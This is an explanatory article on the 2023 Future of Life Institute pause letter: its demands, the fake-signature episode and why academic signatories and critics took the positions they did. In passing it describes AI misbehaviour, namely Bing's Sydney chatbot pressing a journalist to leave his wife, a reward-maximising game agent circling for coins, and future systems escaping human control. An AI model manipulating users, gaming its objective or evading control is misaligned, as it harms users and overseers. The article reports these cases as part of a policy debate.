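# Academic signatories of the 2023 FLI pause letter and their reasons

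## What did the letter ask for, and which academics signed it?

*Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter*, published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in March 2023, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. FLI is a non-profit, founded in 2014, that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. More than a thousand professors signed the letter, as did business figures such as Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Some of the professors were among the best-known researchers in AI, and not all of them agreed with everything in the text.

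### The argument and the demands

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter of barely two pages, argues that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society, so their makers should plan for them with matching care. According to FLI, the laboratories had instead entered an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control.

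FLI then posed four questions in the letter. Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda? Should we automate away all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might one day replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilisation? FLI answered that "unelected tech leaders" must not make these decisions, and that developers should build powerful systems only once they have well-justified confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

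These questions cover very different worries, so a professor who cared about only one of them could still find a reason to sign. Propaganda and job losses are close to what people call present harms, the damage that AI systems already do. Loss of control is a form of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe damage to humanity's future.

FLI justified the timing by quoting OpenAI, which had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. FLI added, "That point is now." The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, FLI said, governments should impose a moratorium. Work on existing systems could continue, and FLI wanted researchers to concentrate on making them safer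 and easier to understand.

During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts to audit them. Systems that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also wanted developers to work with policymakers on:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
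- watermarking and other ways to tell real content from synthetic, and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy.

As precedents for stopping a technology, FLI named human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which makes pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics.

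The letter did not define its central term, "more powerful than GPT-4". On the day of its release, Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that FLI had not explained how to measure a model's "power" or how anyone would verify a pause. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work FLI had cited, also complained that the term was undefined in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Two days after the release, FLI proposed a measure in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It called the total computation used in a training run a good proxy for power, so that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it did not give a number. A threshold at GPT-4's level would also have needed a figure from OpenAI, whose technical report left out the details of how it had built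 the model.

The letter's text also left the length of the pause open to interpretation. In *FLI open letter*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader refused to sign because they thought no audit could prove future systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, certainly not within six months. Another answered that "at least" six months left room for an indefinite pause. FLI conceded in the FAQ that its governance proposals would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

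The letter was urgent because the Future of Life Institute believed artificial general intelligence (AGI) was possible, and "sooner than many expected", though it acknowledged that it might be wrong. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across the full range of intellectual tasks. The institute argued that people who thought AGI was hype could still support the letter, because existing systems were growing more powerful and malicious users could already do harm with them.

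### Who wrote it, and why

FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. FLI says the other signatories did not help draft it and learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), an MIT student paper on the motives of early signatories, reports that FLI personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publication. Nearly all the academics could therefore sign or decline the finished letter but not change it.

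Two physics professors lead FLI: Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is its president, and Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz, is its executive director. Because the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI, some critics suspected that Musk wanted to slow a competitor. Tegmark called the idea "hilarious" and told Reuters that Musk had played no role in drafting the letter. Other critics focused on FLI's philosophy. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reports that many experts linked supporters of the campaign to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future deserve great weight in moral decisions now. FLI answered in its FAQ that it was also deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, and that it had backed laws against them.

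Tegmark's case for a pause rests on competition. A month after signing, he blamed the pace of AI development on "Moloch", the monster that stands for destructive social pressures in Allen Ginsberg's 1956 poem *Howl*. This is a collective-action problem. Even if every laboratory would prefer to slow down provided its rivals did too, a laboratory that slows down alone loses ground and barely changes the outcome, because the others carry on. So they all continue and reach a result that none of them wanted. A pause that binds every laboratory at once, and that everyone can check, removes the penalty for stopping. FLI therefore insisted on a public, verifiable pause that covered all the main developers, with governments stepping in if the developers did not pause.

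The argument depends on what the laboratories' leaders want. FLI believed that they "would like a pause" but felt pressure to keep going. But six months later, in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, Tegmark told Albergotti (2023) that companies were driving at full speed towards a cliff, and that many believed whoever got there first would gain enough power to stop the rest. A company that believes this and thinks it is ahead has a reason to refuse even a pause that binds its rivals.

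In the same interview Tegmark said he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". His main goal had been to legitimise the debate. He thought many people were anxious about AI but kept quiet for fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers". By then the six months had passed without a pause, so this account also spared him from admitting a failure. But there is some evidence of doubt from the time of the letter. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, published in FLI's newsletter of 31 March 2023, Akhil (2023) asked readers how likely it was that laboratories under commercial and geopolitical pressure would pause.

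### The academics on the list

The best record of who signed is a PDF that FLI produced on 5 May 2023, which lists what it called "a sample of the most prominent signatories". Of the 111 people listed, 65 hold or held a professorship or chair.

Several signatories had shaped AI. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and had founded the research institute Mila. Russell, of Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Bart Selman of Cornell had been president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. John Hopfield, an emeritus professor at Princeton, invented associative neural networks. Andrew Barto, emeritus at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, was a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting of the Beijing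 AI Principles.

Academics from other disciplines also signed, including the historian and bestselling author Yuval Noah Harari of the Hebrew University, the economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT, and the philosopher Huw Price of Cambridge. Gillian Hadfield directed an institute for technology and society at Toronto, and Danielle Allen directed an ethics centre at Harvard. The letter lists Gary Marcus, emeritus at New York University, as an "AI researcher", though his professorship was in psychology and neural science.

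Many entries list only a university, so any tally by field must be partial. The table sorts the 65 professors by the discipline, department or institute in their entry.

| Field given in the entry | Professors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, AI and robotics | 21 | Russell (Berkeley), Selman (Cornell), Vincent Conitzer (Carnegie Mellon and Oxford) |
| Physics | 6 | Tegmark (MIT), Aguirre (Santa Cruz), Robert Brandenberger (McGill) |
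| Mathematics and statistics | 3 | Olle Häggström (Chalmers) |
| Engineering and materials science | 3 | Alfonso Ngan (Hong Kong) |
| Biology and neuroethics | 3 | Michael Gillings (Macquarie), Peter Reiner (British Columbia) |
| Philosophy | 2 | Price (Cambridge), Steve Petersen (Niagara) |
| Economics | 1 | Acemoglu (MIT) |
| Media studies | 1 | Peter Asaro (The New School) |
| No clear field | 25 | Harari (Hebrew University), Hopfield (Princeton), Moshe Vardi (Rice), Barto (Massachusetts Amherst) |

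The last row includes many computer scientists, such as Vardi and Barto, so computing's true share is probably about half. Only seven of the 65 worked outside Europe and North America. The sample also includes university researchers without a professor's title, such as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

These proportions can't be generalized to all the academic signatories, because FLI chose the names, and the 65 are only about one in 23 of the more than 1,500 professors it claimed had signed. FLI also applied the label "prominent" loosely. The list includes a children's book author but omits Phillip Isola of MIT and Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand, two professors whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed as signatories.

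Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto computer scientist whose work underlies modern neural networks, did not sign the letter, though people often count him among the signatories. He was working for Google at the time, and when he left a few weeks later he explained that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public before quitting. The mistake probably comes from a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority and lists Hinton as its first signatory. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that many leading figures who had not signed the earlier letter signed this one.

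### False names and conflicting counts

The letter is dated 22 March, but GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) says it was published on Wednesday 29 March. Between those dates, FLI kept it under embargo while gathering names. Someone shared the letter on social media too early, and pranksters found the signature form. Users of the LessWrong thread complained that FLI posted names without checking them first and deleted the fakes only as people noticed them.

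The name of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, briefly appeared among the signatories, but he announced on Twitter that he had not signed. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, citing the Guardian, reports that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, was also listed. In *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, Gorrell reports finding Bill Gates and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, near the top of the list. Aguirre told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's was added.

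FLI responded by freezing the public list. In a notice on the page, it said that it was still collecting signatures but would not display new ones until its vetting had caught up, and that it had directly verified the names near the top. FLI now says that it screens signatures on its open letters with an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. It marks a signature as "verified" only after direct contact with the signatory or a public declaration by them.

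There is better evidence than FLI's own claim that the best-known academics signed. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) confirms Bengio's signature, and Struckman and Kupiec heard from 37 signatories, including Vardi, Reiner and Benjamin Kuipers of Michigan. Obscure names far down the full list are less reliable, especially those added in the first days.

The freeze also explains why two signatory totals from 31 March differ so widely. Kahn had counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, and Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, more than 1,200 the next morning. On 31 March Reuters reported over 1,800, while FLI's newsletter had "over 30,000". Journalists could see only the names on display, whereas FLI could count every signature it had received. This would also explain why the FAQ, dated the same day, lists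 over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, which together far exceed the Reuters total. However, FLI has kept updating that page, so those figures may be later.

By 5 May the total had fallen to 27,565, most likely because vetting had removed fakes and duplicates, although FLI has not published a breakdown. FLI's *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* reported more than 30,000 signatures in September 2023, and its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) page, which is still open for signing, now lists 31,810.

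Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the letter had drawn "over 50,000 signatures" in under two months, but they gave no source, and the figure does not fit this series. It may be a raw total of submissions from before the vetting, but nothing in FLI's published counts supports it, so 31,810 is the safer figure.

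## Why did the best-known professors sign?

Bengio, Russell and Marcus explained in the spring of 2023 why they had signed. Harari published two essays on the dangers of AI that spring but mentioned the letter in neither, and Hopfield seems to have published no reason that year. None of them predicted that the laboratories would stop, and Bengio thought the chance was slim. The four whose views are known feared different things, and much of what they feared could already happen with GPT-4, which the letter would have left in use. Most of them saw a pause as a way to give governments time to catch up.

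### Bengio: machines that pass for people

In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, a post on his website soon after he signed, Bengio started from his belief that the newest AI systems could now pass this test. In the test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Bengio thought the new systems could therefore trick people into thinking they were talking to a peer. He expected people to use this ability for political manipulation, especially through disinformation.

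Bengio also worried about who would control the technology. More powerful tools could concentrate power in a few individuals, companies or countries, which he considered a danger to democracy, global security and markets. He argued that competition had made this worse since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, because less cautious companies had been able to get ahead by cutting back on prudence and ethical oversight. He suspected that many people inside the companies hoped for regulation that would bind everyone equally. Bengio saw the same collective-action problem that Tegmark called Moloch, but he put more faith in law and international treaties than in a voluntary pause. His model was the control of nuclear weapons after the Second World War.

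The letter matches these worries only in part. The Future of Life Institute asked about propaganda and condemned the race between laboratories, but its only objection to concentrated power was that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. Bengio wanted public money for AI in health and climate research, whereas the institute requested it only for technical safety research. The larger gap is that, if existing systems could already pass for people, a halt to training stronger ones would not have stopped anyone from using GPT-4 for propaganda and could only have delayed more persuasive successors. Bengio seems to have accepted this, because he said he signed to alert the public and speed up regulation.

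Some critics found the letter alarmist. Bengio replied that it did not claim GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, a claim he said would be technically wrong. He was right about the text, in which FLI wrote of nonhuman minds that "might eventually" replace people. He thought the more likely danger in the coming years came from people who had bad intentions or did not understand the consequences of their actions.

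He did see a real risk that future systems would break free of human control, though he agreed with Altman that current ones were unlikely to. Discussing this on The New Yorker Radio Hour in 2023, he pointed to Auto-GPT, a program that takes a goal from its user, sets its own sub-goals and uses a model like ChatGPT to pursue them. He said a system that worked this way and was smarter than people could be catastrophic. It might arrive in as few as five years, he said, though he did not know.

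Bengio had changed his mind considerably. He had expected AI at the level of ChatGPT and GPT-4 to take another 10 or 20 years, and human-level AI perhaps 50, which explains why he wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. He signed in response to surprising new evidence rather than a long-held belief, although one surprise is not strong evidence for any particular new date.

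Bengio compared the pause to efforts against climate change, which may look futile but can still reduce future damage. So he could think a pause was worth asking for without expecting to get one.

Bengio's clearest reservation was about longtermism. He wrote that he was "not aligned" with much of what people had written about existential and long-term risks. He wanted to weigh every risk by its size and probability, and he thought estimates became less certain the further ahead one looked. He also thought harm to people alive today was more tangible and should not be set aside. The letter does not mention longtermism, and Bengio could endorse it without accepting everything in its footnotes, which include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of AI far more capable than people, alongside papers on present harms.

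### Russell: the burden of proof

Russell worried more about how little anyone understood the systems than about how convincing they were. He explained why in the Guardian on 2 April 2023, and his research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, published a summary three days later, *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023). In the Guardian article, he described asking Sébastien Bubeck, lead author on a Microsoft study that reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, whether the system had developed its own goals and was pursuing them. Bubeck answered that they had no idea.

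This ignorance comes from the way companies build LLMs. In an interview with CNN (2023), Russell compared such a model to a chain-link fence covering 500 square miles, with about a trillion adjustable links. Developers run 20 or 30 trillion words through it and keep adjusting the links until it predicts the next word well. Then people rate its answers, and developers use the ratings to adjust the links further. Russell likened this step to telling a dog that it is good or bad. No one ever writes down how the system should reason or what it should aim for. Russell thought that making companies publish all the link settings would not help, because the companies could not interpret them either.

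He also suspected that LLMs might acquire goals. He told the World Economic Forum's podcast that people write for a purpose, such as winning an election or persuading someone to marry them, and that a system trained to imitate their writing might do it best by acquiring similar goals. His example was Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which kept urging the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife even after Roose asked for advice on buying a rake.

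The example is weak evidence, and Russell admitted that there could be other explanations. A system trained on many love stories might produce the same text without wanting anything. He told CNN that LLMs might be "very clever pieces of paper", which carry other people's intelligence and have none of their own. Bubeck's answer shows only that nobody could rule out LLMs having goals.

Russell placed the burden of proof on developers, so his argument did not depend on proving that GPT-4 had goals. He said developers should have to show that a system poses no undue risk before releasing it. Speaking to the World Economic Forum, he dismissed the excuse that LLMs are hard to control, saying nobody would accept it from a nuclear plant operator who found it difficult to stop the plant exploding. He added that people trust aircraft because governments regulate their design and the training of pilots.

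Russell also told CNN that because nobody knows how LLMs work, nobody can show that they or their descendants are safe. If he was right, his rule would keep every new LLM off the market until researchers understood how the systems worked, which would almost certainly take more than six months. His long-term remedy was to rebuild AI so that it starts out uncertain about what people want and has to learn it, but he said this had a long way to go.

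Russell's account of the moratorium also differs from the letter's. In the Guardian, he described it as a rule that no developer should release such a system before showing that it is safe enough, whereas the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training for six months. Russell's condition would let a laboratory train a more powerful model during those six months if it kept the model in-house, but would forbid it from releasing a model afterwards without showing that it was safe enough.

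A condition on release would be easier to enforce than a pause on training, because anyone can see when a company releases a product, whereas outsiders may never learn of a training run. However, it would do little about a model that someone steals or that causes harm inside the laboratory, and it would not slow the race to build bigger systems, which was FLI's main complaint. Russell is unlikely to have misunderstood the proposal, since FLI consulted him on the letter. He was also inconsistent, as he told the World Economic Forum that he wanted a pause on both "development and release" so that regulation could catch up.

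The letter's safety standard is unclear in a related way. It calls for systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and in a footnote the Future of Life Institute cites the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, as precedent. Those principles require that systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk". A regulator would have to decide both how certain people must be that a system is safe, which the letter's wording addresses, and how much danger to tolerate, which the OECD's wording addresses. Russell's phrase "undue risk" is closer to the OECD's, and he drew on the same principles in Business Today's *AI guru Prof Stuart Russell explains why he signed a letter* (2023), where he called the deployment of these models a recipe for disaster.

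The near-term disaster he had in mind was misuse. He was "not too concerned at the moment" about GPT-4 going rogue, because LLMs seemed to be bad at long-term planning. But he said someone could have it read what a person posts online and write an article designed to weaken that person's support for Ukraine, and do this for a million people "before lunch". He and Bengio agreed on this point.

Russell did not say whether he had expected a pause. When the podcast's host remarked that there had not been one, he called that debatable. He noted that China had announced rules requiring AI systems to output true information, which LLMs could not guarantee, and that Altman had said OpenAI would not be training GPT-5. This was a generous reading, since neither development came close to the pause FLI had asked for.

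### Marcus: unreliable systems in wide use

Marcus signed although he did not think AGI was near. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, a post he published the day before the letter's official release, he wrote that he still considered LLMs an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, as LeCun did. His near-term fear was "mediocre AI", unreliable systems that huge numbers of people use and that companies connect to other software.

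Marcus argued that harm depends more on power than on intelligence, and that power often comes down to access. An idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. LLMs were gaining access quickly, and Adept had just raised $350 million to let them operate almost any software tool. Criminals were gaining access to LLMs too. He cited a new report in which Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned that LLMs could make online fraud faster and more convincing and help people impersonate others or spread terrorist propaganda.

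Marcus did not think these present or near-term risks were small. He wrote that terrorism with the help of LLMs could lead to nuclear war or the deliberate spread of a dangerous pathogen. But he did not predict extinction. In June he told an interviewer, in remarks printed by the Taipei Times (2023), that the scenarios for it were not concrete enough to concern him much for now. He was more worried that people were building systems they could not control very well.

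Much of the letter's language does not fit this view. The Future of Life Institute wrote of "ever more powerful digital minds", while Marcus thought the systems dangerous because whatever minds they had were so poor. The letter's central demand, a halt to training, also fits his reasons poorly, because it would leave unreliable systems in wide use. A stronger model might even have been more reliable, though Marcus had little reason to expect that, since he thought LLMs a very poor basis for factual accuracy. His view fits best with the letter's request that researchers make existing systems more accurate, transparent and safe.

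Marcus knew about the mismatch before the letter came out, because a colleague had asked him whether it would create unjustified fears of imminent AGI. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, written after the release, he called the letter imperfect and accepted that concerns about its hype were legitimate. He signed and promoted it anyway because almost everyone, even at OpenAI, acknowledged serious risks, but governments and companies had done little about them, and he considered doing nothing "truly the most foolish option."

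Marcus's fears are a good reason to act, but they do not show that a training pause was the right action. Someone could share all of them and prefer, for example, immediate rules for products already on sale. Marcus said it was fine to propose an alternative, but that most critics had not. He did not predict whether the laboratories would comply.

Marcus also objected to critics who attacked the letter's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute (FLI). He wrote that most signatories, including himself and Bengio, "have nothing to do with FLI". This was at least misleading about Bengio, because FLI had consulted him on the letter. Marcus may not have known that, or he may have meant only that Bengio did not work for FLI. His broader point still holds, because he and Bengio had argued publicly about AI in 2019, so a shared school of thought could not explain their agreement.

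### Harari and Hopfield

Harari's argument begins with language. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a New York Times essay published five days before the letter's release, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) called language "the operating system of human culture". They reasoned that laws, money and religions exist because people tell one another stories about them, so a machine that produces language better than most people can influence all of these institutions without a robot body. Harari's co-authors, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and also signed the letter.

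The threat to democracy follows from this. In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, first published in The Economist at the end of April, Harari imagined people arguing online about abortion or climate change with bots they think are human. Trying to persuade a bot is pointless, but the bot can keep refining its messages until they work. It could also win people's trust by forming what feels like a close relationship with them. Harari's example was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after publicly claiming that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Harari thought the claim was probably false but was struck that a chatbot could lead someone to risk his job.

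Harari argued that democracy is a conversation, so it cannot survive if people no longer know whom they are talking to. In his April talk *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, Harari (2023) added that democracies must regulate AI while they can still hold a debate, because they have to debate new rules before adopting them. He answered the objection that a slowdown would help dictatorships by saying that uncontrolled AI would cause chaos, which dictatorships could contain more easily than open societies could.

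Harari argues largely by analogy. His main evidence is social media, whose simple algorithms he blames for polarisation and for Americans' failure to agree on who won an election. Those problems also have other causes, and more capable AI would not necessarily do proportionately more damage. Harari was open about presenting one side, saying that the people who develop AI talk enough about its benefits and that historians and philosophers have the job of pointing out the dangers.

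The two essays and the talk do not mention the letter. Harari's closest remark came in September, in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), a collection of statements by eight signatories. He said that six months earlier leading AI experts had warned that an "alien intelligence" was on its way from our own laboratories. He was describing the experts' warning in his own imagery, and he did not explain why he had signed.

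Harari presumably signed for the reasons in his essays. The letter's question about propaganda reads much like his own writing, and in the New York Times he and his co-authors wanted to "buy time" to modernise institutions. But the policy he proposed was closer to Russell's than to FLI's. In the April talk, he asked governments to ban the release of powerful new AI tools until they were safe. He said explicitly that he did not want to stop all research, pointing out that one can study a virus without releasing it.

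The first rule he proposed was that an AI must disclose that it is an AI. Russell recommended almost the same rule, a ban on impersonating people, as an easy place for governments to start. Bengio had also begun with machines that people mistake for human beings. So three of the four shared a concern that the letter addresses only indirectly, by asking for watermarking.

Hopfield's reasons are unknown. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on Nobel Prize Winners* confirms that he signed in March 2023, but he is not among the eight signatories who gave FLI a statement that September, and he seems not to have explained his decision that year. Geo News' *Nobel laureate who helped create AI 'worried'* (2024) reported that he was unnerved by "something which has no control", but he said this in October 2024, a year and a half after he signed.

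| Professor | Main risk named in 2023 | Was a pause expected? | Stated reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Political manipulation by machines that pass for people | Slim hope | Did not share much of longtermism |
| Russell | Release of systems that nobody understands or can show to be safe | No forecast; later called it debatable whether one had begun | None about the letter, though GPT-4 itself did not worry him much as a rogue system |
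| Marcus | Unreliable LLMs in wide use, including by criminals | No forecast | The letter was imperfect and contained hype |
| Harari | AI's command of language, which could destroy democratic debate | No forecast | None about the letter; wanted to halt release, not all research |

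## Did other academics share the letter's fears?

Other academics shared the letter's fears only in part. Most of the lesser-known signatories who explained themselves worried that companies were building and releasing AI too fast, more than they feared losing control of civilisation. The harms they had in mind ranged from phishing emails to war. Several academics with similar worries refused to support the letter because they thought its wording exaggerated what AI could do and drew attention away from the real dangers.

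### How the MIT students gathered their evidence

Most of what we know about these signatories comes from Struckman and Kupiec, who asked them in the spring of 2023 why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses were public. They also emailed nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, because they expected a message from a fellow MIT address to get through. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 signatories, who read and approved the account of their views, and the others filled in an online form.

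The quotations are therefore reliable, but the sample may not be typical. About three-quarters of the people the students contacted did not take part, and those who did included executives and software developers as well as academics. The students wrote the paper for a course, without peer review, and admitted to "unabashed sampling bias". They rarely gave counts, so "many" could mean ten people or thirty. They also quoted Yu-Ting Kuo, a retired Microsoft vice-president who taught at MIT's business school. He had not signed the letter, so his complaint about the low wages of the people who label OpenAI's training data is not evidence of what signatories thought.

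The timing of the interviews probably affected the answers too. Nearly all took place between 20 April and 8 May, after signatories had seen a month of criticism and no sign of a pause, so they could easily say they had never expected one. The students also spoke to each signatory about the "immediate and non-theoretical" aspects of AI that disturbed them most, which would have made present harms more prominent in the results.

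### Signing without agreeing

According to Struckman and Kupiec, a large majority of the contributors did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and some did not think a pause was the right step. Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand was more typical. He said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but that on average its sentiment matched his own.

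A few wanted the pause FLI had asked for. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist from British Columbia, thought it would be wise to give everybody "a chance to breathe a bit". James Koppel, who has an MIT doctorate in programming languages, went further than the letter. He thought nobody could safely develop a system more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to try.

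Most of the others hoped to influence somebody. Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He believed they had slowed down as a result, though he admitted that no one could know. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver AGI would let a group of researchers or ethicists get in their way.

Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but government regulators would. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. He signed it despite rejecting most of the text because he cared more about who signed it, and that they did so together, than about what it said.

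### What worried them

All the signatories who contributed thought AI was developing too fast, and none would have left it entirely to the market. Winfield thought the problem was "just bad engineering", and asked people to imagine a railway company adopting the software industry's motto, "move fast and break things". Andrew Barto, the reinforcement-learning pioneer, likewise said that an engineer who thinks of a new way to build a bridge does not put it up and let the public try it.

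Barto also had a technical reason for caution, which he discusses in his textbook on reinforcement learning. A designer gives the system an objective function, a formula that scores how well it is doing, and the system searches for whatever scores highest. The designer cannot tell in advance what that will be, and it may not be what they wanted. Struckman and Kupiec give the example of a racing game, where a system told to maximise its score might drive in circles, collecting coins that keep reappearing, and never finish the course. A more powerful system could make the same kind of mistake in the real world.

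Rosman's argument was closest to FLI's. Software developers normally release a product, see what goes wrong and revise it. He thought this method would fail in a possible future with AI where "you only have one shot at getting something right". But he also worried about ordinary crime, such as fraudsters who clone a person's voice from a short recording and ring the family to demand a ransom.

Phillip Isola of MIT, who had spent a year at OpenAI as a visiting researcher, blamed competition over money and power and did not think the developers were villains. His greatest fear was war. It seemed to him "a sure thing" that many countries would adapt these models for fighting, and that the advantage of having the best one would start an arms race. He had supported open-source software all his life, but the question of whether companies should publish such models now made him deeply uncomfortable.

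"Doomsday is not upon us," Vardi said. He would not say whether it was coming, but he wanted people to deal with the dangers already here. He expected phishing emails to become more common and more convincing, and automation to spread from factory work to white-collar jobs.

These signatories would have disagreed about what to do next. Vardi and Isola both raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, though with different degrees of certainty. Rosman wanted to keep the largest models away from the general public. Barto favoured strong rules for industry but said they "should not inhibit research", which fits awkwardly with the call to stop training that he had just signed. They could all sign the letter because it asked for a first step and left most later steps vague.

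### Signatories who spoke elsewhere

Earlier statements are valuable because the MIT interviews came late, when events could already have lowered signatories' expectations. Murray (2023), in an article for the University of California, interviewed computer scientists at its Irvine campus within two weeks of the letter's release. Pierre Baldi, a professor who had signed on the first day, already doubted that anyone could implement a real pause worldwide, but he thought the letter was useful for raising awareness.

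Baldi's colleague Padhraic Smyth signed because researchers can write down the mathematics of how a model learns but have no tools for establishing what a trained model can do. He pointed out that society does not let companies sell new cars or drugs without testing them. Sameer Singh, in the same department, had spent five or six years studying how to interpret language models for much the same reason. He thought their rapid adoption could have catastrophic consequences, but he did not sign. In his view, the real danger was that models seemed intelligent enough for companies to use in critical applications but were less reliable than they looked, and the letter focused on something else.

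Singh's fear is almost identical to Gary Marcus's fear of "mediocre AI", and Marcus signed the letter. At Irvine, too, the signatories and the academic who refused to sign largely agreed about the risks but disagreed about whether an imperfect letter was worth supporting.

Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon gave his reasons in May, in Research!America's *Alliance Discussion with Dr. Vincent Conitzer*. He said new versions of AI models were appearing every six months, before scientists had finished studying the previous ones. Borrowing a comparison from Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, he said people had decades between the Model T and the time when everybody had a car to work out driving licences and rules of the road, but might not have that long with AI.

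Conitzer admitted that he had viewed the letter "somewhat cynically", because the pause was probably never going to happen. He also saw that a partial pause could backfire if the most responsible developers stopped and the least responsible carried on. He would have been happy with a pause that all the key players observed.

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers, had been warning about the dangers of advanced AI for more than a decade, but like some who dismissed the apocalypse, he had low expectations of the pause. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing the whole family in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. In AIM's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*, he called a six-month pause neither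 realistic nor sufficient. He said the signatories had proposed it "for concreteness", to get a discussion going.

In the same article, Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, said he signed because only big technology companies governed an increasingly powerful technology. He wanted democratic control of it.

### The Stochastic Parrots authors object

The best-known academic objection came from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of ever larger language models. A "stochastic parrot" is their term for a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to what they mean. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). FLI cited their paper in the letter's first footnote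 as evidence that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks.

The four replied on 31 March with a joint statement. They agreed with several of FLI's recommendations, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, and had proposed watermarking themselves in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals by steering the debate towards imaginary "powerful digital minds".

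They objected that such language does harm. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reposted the same day, they argued that people who hear a system described as a mind come to believe a sentient being is behind the text, trust its output uncritically, and hold the system responsible for its actions, which lets the company behind it escape blame. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," the four wrote. They were not surprised to see such a letter from a longtermist organisation, but they were "dismayed" by the number of computing professionals who had signed it.

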